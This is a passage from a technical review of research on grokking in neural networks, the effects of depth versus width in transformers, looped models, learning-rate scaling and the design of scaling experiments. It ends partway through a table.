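Varma and colleagues used this to predict two effects and then found both. In *ungrokking*, a network that has already learned the rule goes back to memorising when it trains further on a set well below the critical size. In *semi-grokking*, a network trained on a set near the critical size improves late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on new examples. Successful predictions support an explanation more strongly than a fit to known results does, though the team tested these predictions on a task with an exact rule.

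The theory also implies that stronger weight decay should not change the critical size, because it does not affect which circuit is more efficient. It can, however, change how long the network takes to switch circuits.

### Weight norm at the start of training

The delay also depends on how large the weights are when training begins. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each weight norm, and the loss on new examples at the same point. Training loss was high at small norms, then fell to near zero and stayed there as the norm grew. Loss on new examples was lowest in a narrow range of norms and rose on both sides.

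A network that starts with a weight norm above this range soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalise. Its training loss is then almost zero, so weight decay is nearly the only force still changing the weights. If weight decay shrinks them by a fraction γ at each step, the norm after t steps is

w(t) = w₀ × e^(−γt)

and it reaches the good range, at norm w_c, after

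t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with starting weights twice the usual size. The time to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. With starting weights half the usual size, the network always generalised quickly.

Liu and colleagues could therefore create grokking where it does not normally occur. On images of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. They got weaker grokking on film reviews with starting weights six times the usual size, and on molecules with starting weights three times the usual size. With the usual starting weights, there was no grokking on either, and with larger datasets it became weaker or vanished. They also nearly eliminated grokking in arithmetic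 by keeping the weight norm small throughout training.

This account and the circuit account are compatible. Circuit efficiency concerns which solution the network reaches, and the norm calculation concerns how long that takes. In both accounts, long training matters because weight decay needs time to act.

### The dispute over model size

Two studies from 2024 found opposite effects of model size on the amount of data a network needs. Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that larger models need less data to learn modular addition. A model of width 64 got nearly all new pairs right after training on 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models need more data to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative.

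| | Modular addition | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on new examples | Nearly 100% | About 87% |
| Training examples | 2,000 to 4,000 | About 2,100 to 21,000 |
| Model | Decoder, 1 layer, width 32 to 64 | Encoder, width 16 to 256, or 2 to 6 layers |
| Vocabulary | A little over 113 tokens | About 30,000 tokens |
| Starting weights | No enlargement reported | 10 times the usual size |
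| Evidence for the size effect | Data needed for near-perfect accuracy | Data needed for about 80% accuracy |

The two teams also define critical size differently. Huang, Hu and colleagues follow Varma and colleagues, who define it as the size at which two circuits are equally efficient. Zhu and colleagues define it as the size of the smallest dataset with which a model fits its training examples and reaches a chosen accuracy on new ones. Their number can depend on how well the training recipe suits the model.

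The film-review experiments used an unusual recipe, with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, so each step shrank the weights by one part in 100,000. According to the formula from Liu and colleagues, undoing a tenfold enlargement of the starting weights at that rate takes about 230,000 steps. In the one-layer run that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, accuracy on new reviews jumped after about 350,000 steps. Much of the delay may therefore be the time weight decay needed to shrink the enlarged starting weights.

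Zhu and colleagues used this recipe at every model size. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, using a single setting made large models look worse than they were, and the same may have happened here. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results of their larger models partly to weak regularisation.

Model size also depends mostly on different weights in the two studies. A one-layer film-review model with a width of 128 has 3.8 million weights in its embedding table for 30,000 tokens and about 200,000 in its layer, so widening the model mostly enlarges the table. In the addition models, most of the weights are in the layer.

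Results from Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the studies, because even for modular addition larger models did not always do better. With 2,600 training pairs, accuracy on new pairs first rose with width, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and then rose again. This pattern is called *double descent*, after the two falls in error. The smallest models could not memorise all the pairs, so learning part of the rule helped them fit the training data. Models of medium width could memorise every pair, so they could fit the data without the rule. In still wider models, the rule became the more efficient solution. Someone who tested only widths of 8 to 32 would have concluded that larger models need more data.

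The film-review models may lie on the falling part of such a curve. The dip disappeared in modular addition with 4,000 or more pairs, and the best film-review results also came from the larger models trained on the most data. Training wider models with settings tuned for each width would test this explanation.

#### Memorisation speed

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied which model sizes show a delay. They trained two-layer transformers of widths 10 to 1,000 on modular division. They measured generalisation time as how long a model took to answer new division problems, and memorisation time as how long it took to learn the same quantity of random answers, which follow no rule.

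The memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the model's storage the data would fill. Song and Ye estimated storage at 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113 with half of the possible problems in training, the answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Their fit for memorisation time is

epochs ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 × f)

where f is the fraction of storage filled. Data that fills half of the storage takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise, and data that fills a tenth takes about 37. Parameter count and data therefore affect the memorisation time through their ratio, much as unique tokens per parameter set the best recipe for repeated text.

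Small models generalised before they could memorise, so they showed no delay even when they had enough storage. Larger models memorised faster and showed grokking. The model size at which memorising and generalising took equally long correlated almost perfectly with the size at which every run began to show a delay, although the delay appeared at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. According to the fitted curves, no model size would grok consistently at moduli above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at moduli from 173 to 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

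A larger model can therefore have a longer delay without needing more data. Larger models also generalised sooner, in a time roughly inversely proportional to their parameter count. Stopping every run at the same epoch would not favour small models on this task, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the film-review result.

#### Data that only memorisation can fit

The mix of training data can raise the model size needed to generalise. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained models on 3,000 modular additions and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers. To generalise on addition, a model had to be about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone. The number of random problems made little difference. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size required.

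The team suggests that emergent abilities in language models may have a similar cause, since those models must also store many facts while learning general skills. The experiment shows that an ability can seem to need a large model because of the other data the model is trained on. But the models ranged from 1 layer with a width of 64 to 8 layers with a width of 1,024, so depth grew with parameter count. Each reported accuracy was also the best of three runs.

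### The ratio of inferred to atomic facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) separated the amount of data from its composition. The models learned *atomic facts*, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and *inferred facts* that combine two of them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The facts were artificial, and the main set-up had 2,000 entities with 20 random atomic facts each, or 40,000 in total. The models were trained on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, then tested on inferred facts they had not seen.

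The standard model had 8 layers and a width of 768, and was trained with a weight decay of 0.1. The training data had 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact that could be used in a training inference. The model fitted this data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new inferred facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps.

#### Ratio and dataset size

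Raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts made the model generalise sooner. At a ratio of 18, it answered 96.7% of the new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalisation was not delayed.

More inferred facts also mean more data, so Wang and colleagues then fixed the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, which changes both kinds of fact in proportion. The number of epochs between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same. Results at other ratios were consistent with this. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, and that earlier work was wrong to give a critical amount of data.

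The number of facts that each circuit has to store explains the result. Let A be the number of atomic facts and φ the ratio. A memorising circuit stores every fact separately, or A + φA in total. The generalising circuit looks up one atomic fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of the atomic facts, or 2A. Memorising therefore requires at least

(A + φA)/2A = (1 + φ)/2

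times as much storage. The amount of data, A, cancels out. The advantage is 3.2 at a ratio of 5.4, 5 at a ratio of 9 and 9.5 at a ratio of 18.

This also fits the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues. In arithmetic modulo 113, adding training pairs gives more examples of the same rule over the same 113 numbers, which in effect raises the ratio. In the fixed-ratio experiment, a larger dataset also adds atomic facts to store. Both results follow from circuit efficiency, but "data size" means something different in each.

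Measured in steps instead of epochs, generalisation does take longer on a larger dataset, because each epoch contains more batches. The faster learning at higher ratios could also come from covering more of the possible inferences. Every entity in this task had 20 facts, so each usable atomic fact could begin about 19 inferences. A ratio of 18 therefore covers about 95% of all possible inferences, and a ratio of 5.4 covers 28%. A second task, comparing attributes such as people's ages, makes this explanation less likely. Its ratios ran from 3.6 to 12.6 and covered at most a few per cent of the possible comparisons, yet a higher ratio still made generalisation faster.

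#### Other results

Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. Stronger weight decay sped up generalisation, and names made of two tokens instead of one delayed it.

Wang and colleagues also tested inferences from atomic facts that had never appeared in any training inference. When the task was to combine two such facts, the model failed even after 2 million steps, because nothing in training led it to store those facts in the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place. It eventually succeeded when the lower and upper layers shared weights. The model succeeded at the comparison task without this change, looking up both facts in the same layers. Longer training can therefore bring out a skill that the data and model design already favour, but it does not guarantee every kind of generalisation.

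### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Some writers hope grokking will help developers who are running out of training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that longer training might move a model from memorising to understanding without new data. It bases this on small arithmetic experiments, and the evidence from language models is much weaker.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE model, which was trained in nearly a single pass over its text. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

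Different training passages reached a stable loss at different times. Test scores improved steadily only after many passages had done so, and this improvement came later for mathematics and code than for the other subjects. The team then matched groups of passages with similar test questions and found that scores on those questions rose after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, which they call "local grokking". They did not find the pattern seen in small experiments, in which a model learns most of its training data at once and later generalises to most of the test.

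The main weakness is the measure of memorisation. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that, in single-pass training, a model can have a low loss on a passage it has not yet processed. Such a passage may simply be easy to predict. They also mainly analysed test questions that the model answered correctly by the end, and neighbouring checkpoints are about 500 billion tokens apart in OLMoE's 5-trillion-token training run. The results show that test scores can improve after the loss on similar text has settled, but they do not establish that the model switched from memorising to using a rule.

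In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the delay, and that the study has no separate set of unseen examples. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They then separated the pairs by whether their key phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

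Across five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on phrases in the training text before they reached it on phrases absent from that text. The team compared this gap with the gaps from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes and kept only patterns where it was significant in at least two of three runs. Random splits control for group size but not difficulty, and phrases that occur in ordinary text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway. The 60-million-parameter model had also processed only about 3 tokens per parameter, so it was at the start of learning and had not fitted its training text. The experiment shows a lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, but it does not show accuracy on unfamiliar phrases recovering after the model memorises its training text.

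### Runs of one to four epochs

The small experiments used far more passes over the data than ordinary pretraining does. The epoch counts below are calculated from the published step counts, batch sizes and dataset sizes, assuming the film-review run used all 21,072 training reviews.

| Experiment | Epochs to fit the training data | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, Zhu and colleagues | Under 500 | About 3,500 |
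| Film reviews, Zhu and colleagues | About 120 | About 2,100 |
| Inferred facts at a ratio of 7.2, Wang and colleagues | About 23 | About 1,100 |
| Inferred facts at a ratio of 18, Wang and colleagues | Under 18 | Under 18 |

Besides the number of epochs, grokking differs from large language model training in that the network first fits its training set almost perfectly, which a large language model cannot do. OLMoE processed about 725 tokens per parameter, nearly all of them new. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in tiny models, it could store about 0.001 bits per token, while a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 3 bits per token. Even a hundred times that capacity would be too little. The training loss therefore stays well above zero, and gradients from the data keep changing the weights along with weight decay. A run of one to four epochs on a large corpus does not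 meet the conditions of the small grokking experiments, and repeated text helps less with each pass.

Parts of a corpus might still meet the conditions for grokking. A fact or a worked sum can appear thousands of times in a single pass, in many wordings, which is equivalent to training on it for thousands of epochs while other text is seen once. The model could plausibly grok this repeated material, and the ratio of inferred to atomic facts could vary greatly between subjects. Neither pretraining study measured how often the relevant facts recurred or compared the model with one trained on a different mix. Small research models trained for hundreds of epochs on a few million tokens are much closer to the original grokking conditions, so a late improvement in one of them is weak evidence about a model trained for a few epochs.

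## Depth and width

A developer can add parameters to a transformer by stacking more layers or by widening the existing ones. A wider layer can compute more in parallel, while an added layer can build on the results of the layers below it.

### Dependent steps

If h₁ is a token's vector as it enters the first layer and f₁ is the calculation whose result that layer adds to it, then

h₂ = h₁ + f₁(h₁)

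h₃ = h₂ + f₂(h₂)

and so on up the stack. The second layer can use whatever the first has written into h₂, but the first cannot use anything the second finds. The attention heads inside one layer all read the same vectors at the same moment, so they cannot use one another's results either. Widening a layer makes room for more heads and more feed-forward units, which work in parallel. To carry out steps in sequence, where each step needs the result of the one before, the network needs more layers.

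This limit applies to one pass through the network. A model that writes out its intermediate steps as text reads them back as input, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers.

### Why an induction head needs two layers

Induction heads are the best-understood example. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 in small attention-only transformers. If the text so far is "Ada Quill laughed and Ada", with one token per word and an invented surname, the best guess for the next word is "Quill".

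An attention head works by matching. The current position sends out a query, every earlier position offers a key, and the head copies information from the positions whose keys match. To predict "Quill", a head at the last word has to find the word that came after the earlier "Ada". Before the first layer, however, the vector for "Quill" contains only that word and its position, with no trace of its neighbour, so a query for "the word after Ada" has nothing to match. Two layers solve the problem:

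1. In the first layer, a head at "Quill" attends to the previous word and adds a record that this word was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, a head at the final "Ada" searches for a position with that record, finds "Quill" and copies it to the output.

A one-layer model can store in its weights that "Quill" tends to follow "Ada", but only if the pair was common in training. It fails with invented names, and extra width doesn't help because every added head still reads the original vectors. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, which copy from earlier in the input, formed abruptly early in training in models with at least two layers but did not form in one-layer models. A one-layer model is therefore a poor guide to how larger models copy from their input, however many parameters it has.

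### Multi-step lookup

A model needs more layers to answer questions that chain together more facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that combines stored facts has to find the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Each lookup is called a *hop*. If a layer can do only one lookup, the model needs at least k layers to answer a question with k hops.

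The artificial version has 200 entities and 10 relations, with one fact for each pair of entity and relation, or 2,000 facts in total. The input is an entity followed by k relations, and the model has to give the final entity in a single pass.

Width can replace depth here only if the model stores the answers to longer questions directly. The number of different questions with k hops is

200 × 10^k

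or 20,000 for two hops, 20 million for five and 200 trillion for twelve. A model that stored every two-hop answer could halve the number of steps at the cost of ten times the storage. Beyond a few hops, storing whole answers is impossible for any realistic number of parameters. In practice, depth requirements were higher than one layer per hop. The team's networks applied 24 layers in sequence to learn questions of up to 13 hops, and 32 layers to learn 16 hops, or about two layers per hop.

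Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested whether a model could decide if one point in a network of links can be reached from another. Chen restricted attention so that each point reads only its direct neighbours, so information travels at most one link per layer. If the two points are eight links apart, no signal can pass between them in seven layers, whatever the width. Accuracy stayed at chance until the number of steps matched the difficulty of the problem, then rose abruptly.

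Chen also cites theoretical work that limits transformers of fixed depth to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve if their width grows moderately with the length of the input. Chen treats step-by-step problems as outside this class. Computer scientists commonly believe this, but nobody has proved it for most such problems, so examples like the graph task are firmer evidence than the general claim.

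### Shape at equal parameter count

Depth and width compete for the same parameters. Leaving out the embedding tables, N ≈ 12Ld², so at a fixed parameter count

d = √(N/12L)

and four times the layers means half the width, because 12 × 4L × (d/2)² is again 12Ld².

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the loss depends mainly on the total parameter count and only weakly on the model's shape. Tay and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that shape hardly affected the loss before fine-tuning, but that deeper, narrower models did better after it.

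More recent evidence favours depth before fine-tuning too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, compares two small language models with 1.01 billion parameters each outside the embeddings, one with 36 layers and one with 9. By the formula above, their widths would be about 1,530 and 3,060. The 36-layer model was consistently better, even though the 9-layer model was larger in total. An embedding table for the report's vocabulary of 65,029 tokens would take about 200 million weights in the 9-layer model and 100 million in the 36-layer model.

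The report compares only one pair of models, by their scores on test questions. The deeper model also uses more memory during training, because the stored intermediate results grow as L × d, the number of layers times the width. Using four times the layers at half the width doubles the memory needed for these results. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not establish at what depth the advantage of adding layers disappears.

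#### Why moderate changes of shape matter little

The scaling law with separate terms for width and depth, from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, helps to reconcile these findings. Its penalty for limited size is roughly

a/d + b/L

where a and b are constants. With Ld² held fixed, this penalty is smallest when

a/d = 2b/L

The best ratio of width to depth is then a/2b at every model size. At equal N, doubling the depth from its best value raises the penalty by 11%, and halving it raises the penalty by 14%. Differences this small are easy to miss because the penalty is only part of the loss. Using four times the best depth raises the penalty by 42%, and using a quarter of it raises the penalty by 67%.

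The ratio of width to depth is about 42 for the deep Index model and about 340 for the shallow one. Well-known open models mostly lie between about 40 and 130. The shallow model's proportions are therefore extreme, and Kaplan and colleagues also saw exceptions to their rule at extreme proportions. Its poor result is compatible with a weak dependence on the ratio in the normal range. Levine and colleagues disputed in 2020 that the best ratio is constant, arguing that for large models the best depth grows only as the logarithm of the width.

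### The Gemstones models

*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) released a set of 22 models that separates shape from size much better than earlier sets do. The models fall into five size groups, from 50 million to 2 billion parameters including embeddings, with widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. Each of the larger size groups has a model of ordinary proportions, a wide one and a deep one.

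The number of training tokens also varies independently. Every model trained on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and the team saved a copy every 2 billion, so researchers can choose copies that match in total tokens or in tokens per parameter. For instance, a 50-million-parameter model after 8 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model after 320 billion have both processed 160 tokens per parameter. The constant learning rate makes the copies comparable with one another but leaves their losses higher than those of finished runs. The team also took ten copies of each model from the first 100 billion tokens and trained them 10% further while lowering the learning rate to zero.

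Deeper models answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than shallower ones that used about the same computation. The table shows the three models with about 1 billion parameters, from most to least accurate. The parameter counts are estimates that assume 15d² weights per layer, where d is the width, and two embedding tables for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The per-layer figure fits the published size groups.

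| Layers | Width | Width / layers | N, without embeddings | N, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,280 | 36 | 885 million | 1.01 billion |
| 18 | 1,792 | 100 | 867 million | 1.05 billion |
| 8 | 2,560 | 320 | 786 million | 1.04 billion |

The team matched the sizes with embeddings included, which leaves the deepest model with about 13% more weights in its layers than the shallowest. If doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%, as Kaplan and colleagues measured, that difference should lower the loss by a little under 1%. Some of the deeper models' advantage over the 8-layer model may therefore come from having more of their weights in layers and fewer in embeddings. The 36-layer model also did better than the 18-layer model, and that comparison is cleaner because their layer weights differ by only 2%. Both shapes are also close to those of ordinary models.

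Among models with at least 500 million parameters, deeper ones also had consistently lower loss. This held on four collections of web text, although the models had trained on only one. Kaplan and colleagues had called the effect of a model's shape weak, and a small but consistent effect fits both sets of results.

McLeish and colleagues found that deep models needed fewer arithmetic operations to reach a given loss, while wide models needed fewer hours of computer time. A computer can split one large matrix multiplication across many chips, but it has to finish one layer before it can start the next for the same text. The team used a common method that splits the work within layers, and methods that give different layers to different chips might favour depth more. Whether deep models are more efficient therefore depends on whether the budget is operations or time.

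#### Effects on scaling laws

The fitted scaling law depended on the choice of runs, as it had for Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer. In one of the Gemstones fits, with embeddings counted, the best N grew as C^0.46 when the fit used all the checkpoints and as C^0.80 when it used only those trained on more than 120 billion tokens. These later checkpoints cover less than a threefold range of tokens, so they contain little information about short runs. Even a set of models with many shapes can give a misleading law if one quantity, such as tokens, barely varies across the fitted runs.

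### How much depth large models use

Depth limits how much sequential computation a model can do, and a trained model may use much less than that limit. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and also on other Llama and Qwen models. Most of their measurements used ten random problems from GSM8K.

The size of what each layer adds to a token's vector, relative to the size of the vector, was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

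A small addition can still matter, so they also removed layers one at a time. They ran a problem normally and recorded the contribution c that each layer made. Then they ran it again while skipping one layer, passing that layer's input on unchanged, and recorded the new contribution c′ of every later layer. The effect on a later layer is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that a connection the model rarely used would still count.

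Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although it changed the final prediction about as much. They then skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

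The team thinks the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. Another test supports this. They applied the model's output table to the vector after each layer, a method known as the *logit lens*, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the same point, near the middle of the network.

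#### Harder problems and larger models

If a model solved problems step by step across its layers, it should use later layers for harder problems. One study tested this with 20 examples at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition math problems, and at each number of steps in a set of multi-step factual questions. The average depth of the influential layers did not change with difficulty.

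They also asked whether a larger model does anything a smaller one does not. For Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, they fitted a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one and measured how well each map predicted the large model's vectors. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model corresponded to one halfway through the large model. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

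This last test is weaker than the layer-skipping experiments. A diagonal pattern shows which layers correspond, but the part of the large model's vectors that the map does not predict could contain new computation. The large model also has about nine times as many parameters as the small one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

Depth may still be useful despite these findings. In a regression on 132 open base models, greater depth predicted better test scores even after the team controlled for other measures of scale, although the models also differed in data and training recipe. The team also cites a study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU score but harmed its performance in mathematics.

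Training data may explain part of the unused depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps in a calculation did reach later layers. The effect was stronger when the models did not have to predict the questions' wording, which is largely unpredictable. This evidence comes from only four example problems, but together with the multi-hop results it suggests that transformers can learn to use their depth for sequential steps when this helps with the training task. It may help less often with ordinary text.

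### Recurrent-depth models

Adding layers normally adds parameters, so an experiment that makes a model deeper at constant width cannot separate the two. *Recurrent-depth* models, also known as looped transformers, get around this by sending each token's vector through the same layers several times. With L distinct layers and T loops, the network applies L × T layers in sequence, but N stays at about 12Ld². The computation per token grows with T, so the formula for the training computation becomes roughly

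C ≈ 6NDT

if N excludes embeddings.

Kohli and colleagues used a block of 4 layers and trained separate models with 1 to 8 loops on the multi-hop task. They started with short questions and added longer ones each time accuracy on new questions reached 95%. Models with more loops generally learned longer chains, with the same number of parameters. The model with six loops reached 13 hops, while those with seven and eight both reached 16. A model whose number of loops varied randomly between 2 and 8 during training did better than any of these and exceeded 90% accuracy on questions of 22 hops.

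The number of loops can also change after training. The team trained several models on questions of up to 12 hops and then ran them with extra loops. A model trained with 6 loops could answer questions of up to 14 hops, and one trained with 8 loops up to 19. Too many loops made the answers worse. As loops were added, the margin between the scores of the right answer and its closest rival rose to a peak and then shrank, sooner for some models than for others.

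#### Depth without parameters, or shared weights

A second experiment from the same team shows that looping changes more than depth. It used a two-hop task that Wang and colleagues had studied earlier. They had found that ordinary transformers fail on this task when the facts in a question never appeared in any two-hop training example. The team kept 5% of the 40,000 facts out of all the two-hop training questions.

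| Model | Distinct layers | Layers applied in sequence | Combined the held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 4 | 4 | No |
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 8 | 8 | No |
| 4 layers, looped twice | 4 | 8 | Yes |

The 8-layer model failed even though it is as deep as the looped one and has about twice as many layer weights. Shared weights explain the difference, as they did for Wang and colleagues, because they make every fact available on every loop. More loops also sped up learning, with the four-loop model succeeding after about 2,000 epochs and the two-loop model after about 7,000.

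Changing the number of loops in a looped model changes its depth but not its parameter count. A looped model and an ordinary model of the same depth differ in both weight sharing and parameter count, so comparing them doesn't separate those two effects.

Chen went further and looped a single layer with fewer than 1 million parameters, training it with up to 16 loops. On nested true-or-false logic and on relations described in text, this model came within two percentage points of ordinary transformers with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters. On the graph task, it handled longer paths than those in its training data, while the ordinary models mostly failed on them. Adding loops doesn't increase peak memory, but computation time grows in proportion to the number of loops.

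Adding depth without adding parameters has limits in language modelling. According to Kohli and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. Compared with ordinary models of the same effective depth, the looped models had a stronger bias towards reasoning but were worse at memorising and at predicting text. A model with fewer weights has less room to store facts, and ordinary text contains a great many. The synthetic tasks favour looping because they need many steps but few stored facts.

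### Depth and the training recipe

Depth affects how a network trains as well as what it can compute. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case in which this caused confusion. The models in the paper learned facts about a group of invented entities and the relations between them. A second group had the same pattern of relations, with one counterpart for every entity in the first. The models were told the counterparts of some entities during training and were tested on the others. To answer, a model had to recognise that two entities play the same role in their groups.

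The default model had one layer and a width of 128. When the team added layers at that width and kept the other settings fixed, the deeper models often did worse on analogies, even though they improved at combining two known facts. This seemed to be because the one-layer model had aligned the embeddings of the two groups so that one constant shift led from each entity to its counterpart, while the four-layer model had not. The team suggests that extra parameters allow more ways to fit the training data without this structure.

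When Minegishi and colleagues tried several learning rates for the deeper models, those models also reached high accuracy on analogical reasoning. The original fixed rate, 0.0001, had suited the one-layer model better. The researchers warn that the apparent harm from depth may come from the optimisation and not from a limit of the architecture.

It is still unclear whether the same is true of width. At the same learning rate, models of width 64 almost never learned the analogies, widths of 128 and 256 often succeeded, and a width of 512 did worse again. The published search over learning rates covers deeper models but not wider ones, so the drop at 512 may also be due to the learning rate. Experiments by Lourie and colleagues showed that small networks are sensitive to such hyperparameters.

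#### Rescaling the learning rate

A *parametrisation* in this sense is a set of rules for how the starting weights, learning rates and layer outputs should change with network size. It is meant to let a researcher tune a small model and carry the settings over to a larger one.

The learning rate should depend on width because AdamW and similar optimizers change every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. In a layer of width d, each unit adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If all d weights shift in a coordinated direction, the unit's output changes by about d times the learning rate. In a model twice as wide, the same learning rate causes twice the change, which can make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the change constant.

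Depth has a similar effect because the contributions of all L layers add up in one vector. Their sum grows as √L if they point in unrelated directions, and as L if training pushes them in the same direction. Researchers disagree about which case matters more. McLeish and colleagues cite work from 2023 that argues for scaling the contributions by 1/√L and work from 2025 that argues for 1/L.

For the Gemstones models they chose

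learning rate = 5/(d × √L)

after short trial runs with four extreme shapes. The best learning rates for these shapes varied widely, but after rescaling by d × √L, all four curves had their best point at about the same value. Since d × √L is the square root of Ld², the rule depends only on the number of weights in the layers. By this rule, models of different shapes but equal size should use the same learning rate, and the rate should fall as N^(−1/2), leaving embeddings out. For the three models of about 1 billion parameters, it gives between 0.00065 and 0.00069.

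The learning-rate rule matters for the Index comparison because Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report tuning the rate separately for their two shapes. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model did clearly better with a rate of 0.0005 than with 0.0002. If the Gemstones rule is right, one rate suits both shapes about equally, so the comparison is fair. If the rate should instead be inversely proportional to L rather than √L, the 36-layer model needed half the rate of the 9-layer one, and a shared rate would have disadvantaged at least one of them.

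The rule for the Gemstones models has weaknesses too. The trial runs lasted 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the full training run. The team kept batch size and weight decay the same for every shape. The loss of some of the widest models also jumped suddenly, and the team had to return to earlier checkpoints and change the learning rate for the most extreme ones. Halving the learning rate for a set of comparison runs raised the losses slightly and left the scaling-law fits broadly similar. The advantage of depth over ordinary proportions is therefore fairly secure in this set of models, but the widest ones may have done poorly partly because of how they were trained.

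## Designing experiments that separate the quantities

A training recipe sets the quantities of scale jointly, so several of them change at each step in a series of models of increasing size. To find out which one causes an effect, a researcher has to vary them separately, by training models of one size on very different amounts of text and models of different sizes on the same amounts. Small models are enough for much of this work, and the choice of runs matters more than their number.

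### What each ladder mixes together

On a plot of log D against log N, each ladder of model sizes is a line. The line is flat if all sizes train on the same number of tokens, rises at 45 degrees if they train on the same number of tokens per parameter, and falls at 45 degrees if they use the same computation. Along any one line, N determines D, D/N and the computation, so any quantity that changes on the ladder can explain an effect equally well.

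The Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same number of tokens. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) instead increases the number of tokens in proportion to model size, training models of 135 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each group of models with the same amount of computation to find the best model size for each compute budget.

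| Ladder | Explanations it mixes | Explanation it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens | Size, tokens per parameter, computation | Total tokens |
| Same tokens per parameter | Size, total tokens, computation | Tokens per parameter |
| Same computation | Size, total tokens, tokens per parameter | Computation |

Each ladder of model sizes holds one quantity constant, which rules out that quantity as the sole cause of any change along the ladder. Adding more sizes to the same ladder rules out no further explanations, but adding a ladder that holds a different quantity constant rules out another. Comparing models at equal loss follows a fourth, curved line and also rules out only one explanation. Most ladders also add layers as N grows, so depth remains a possible cause in those ladders.

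### Lines of equal effect

Crossing several sizes with several ratios fills an area of the chart instead of a line. The researcher can then measure the effect of a method, such as the loss without it minus the loss with it, at every point and draw lines through points with the same effect, as a map does for height. Suppose the vertical axis is log N and the horizontal axis is log U/N. If the effect changes steadily, it follows

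effect = c + a × log N + b × log(U/N)

Here a is the change for a tenfold increase in size at a fixed ratio, and b is the change for a tenfold increase in the ratio at a fixed size. The lines of equal effect have a slope of −b/a.

| Fitted values | Lines of equal effect | The effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | Vertical | Unique tokens per parameter |
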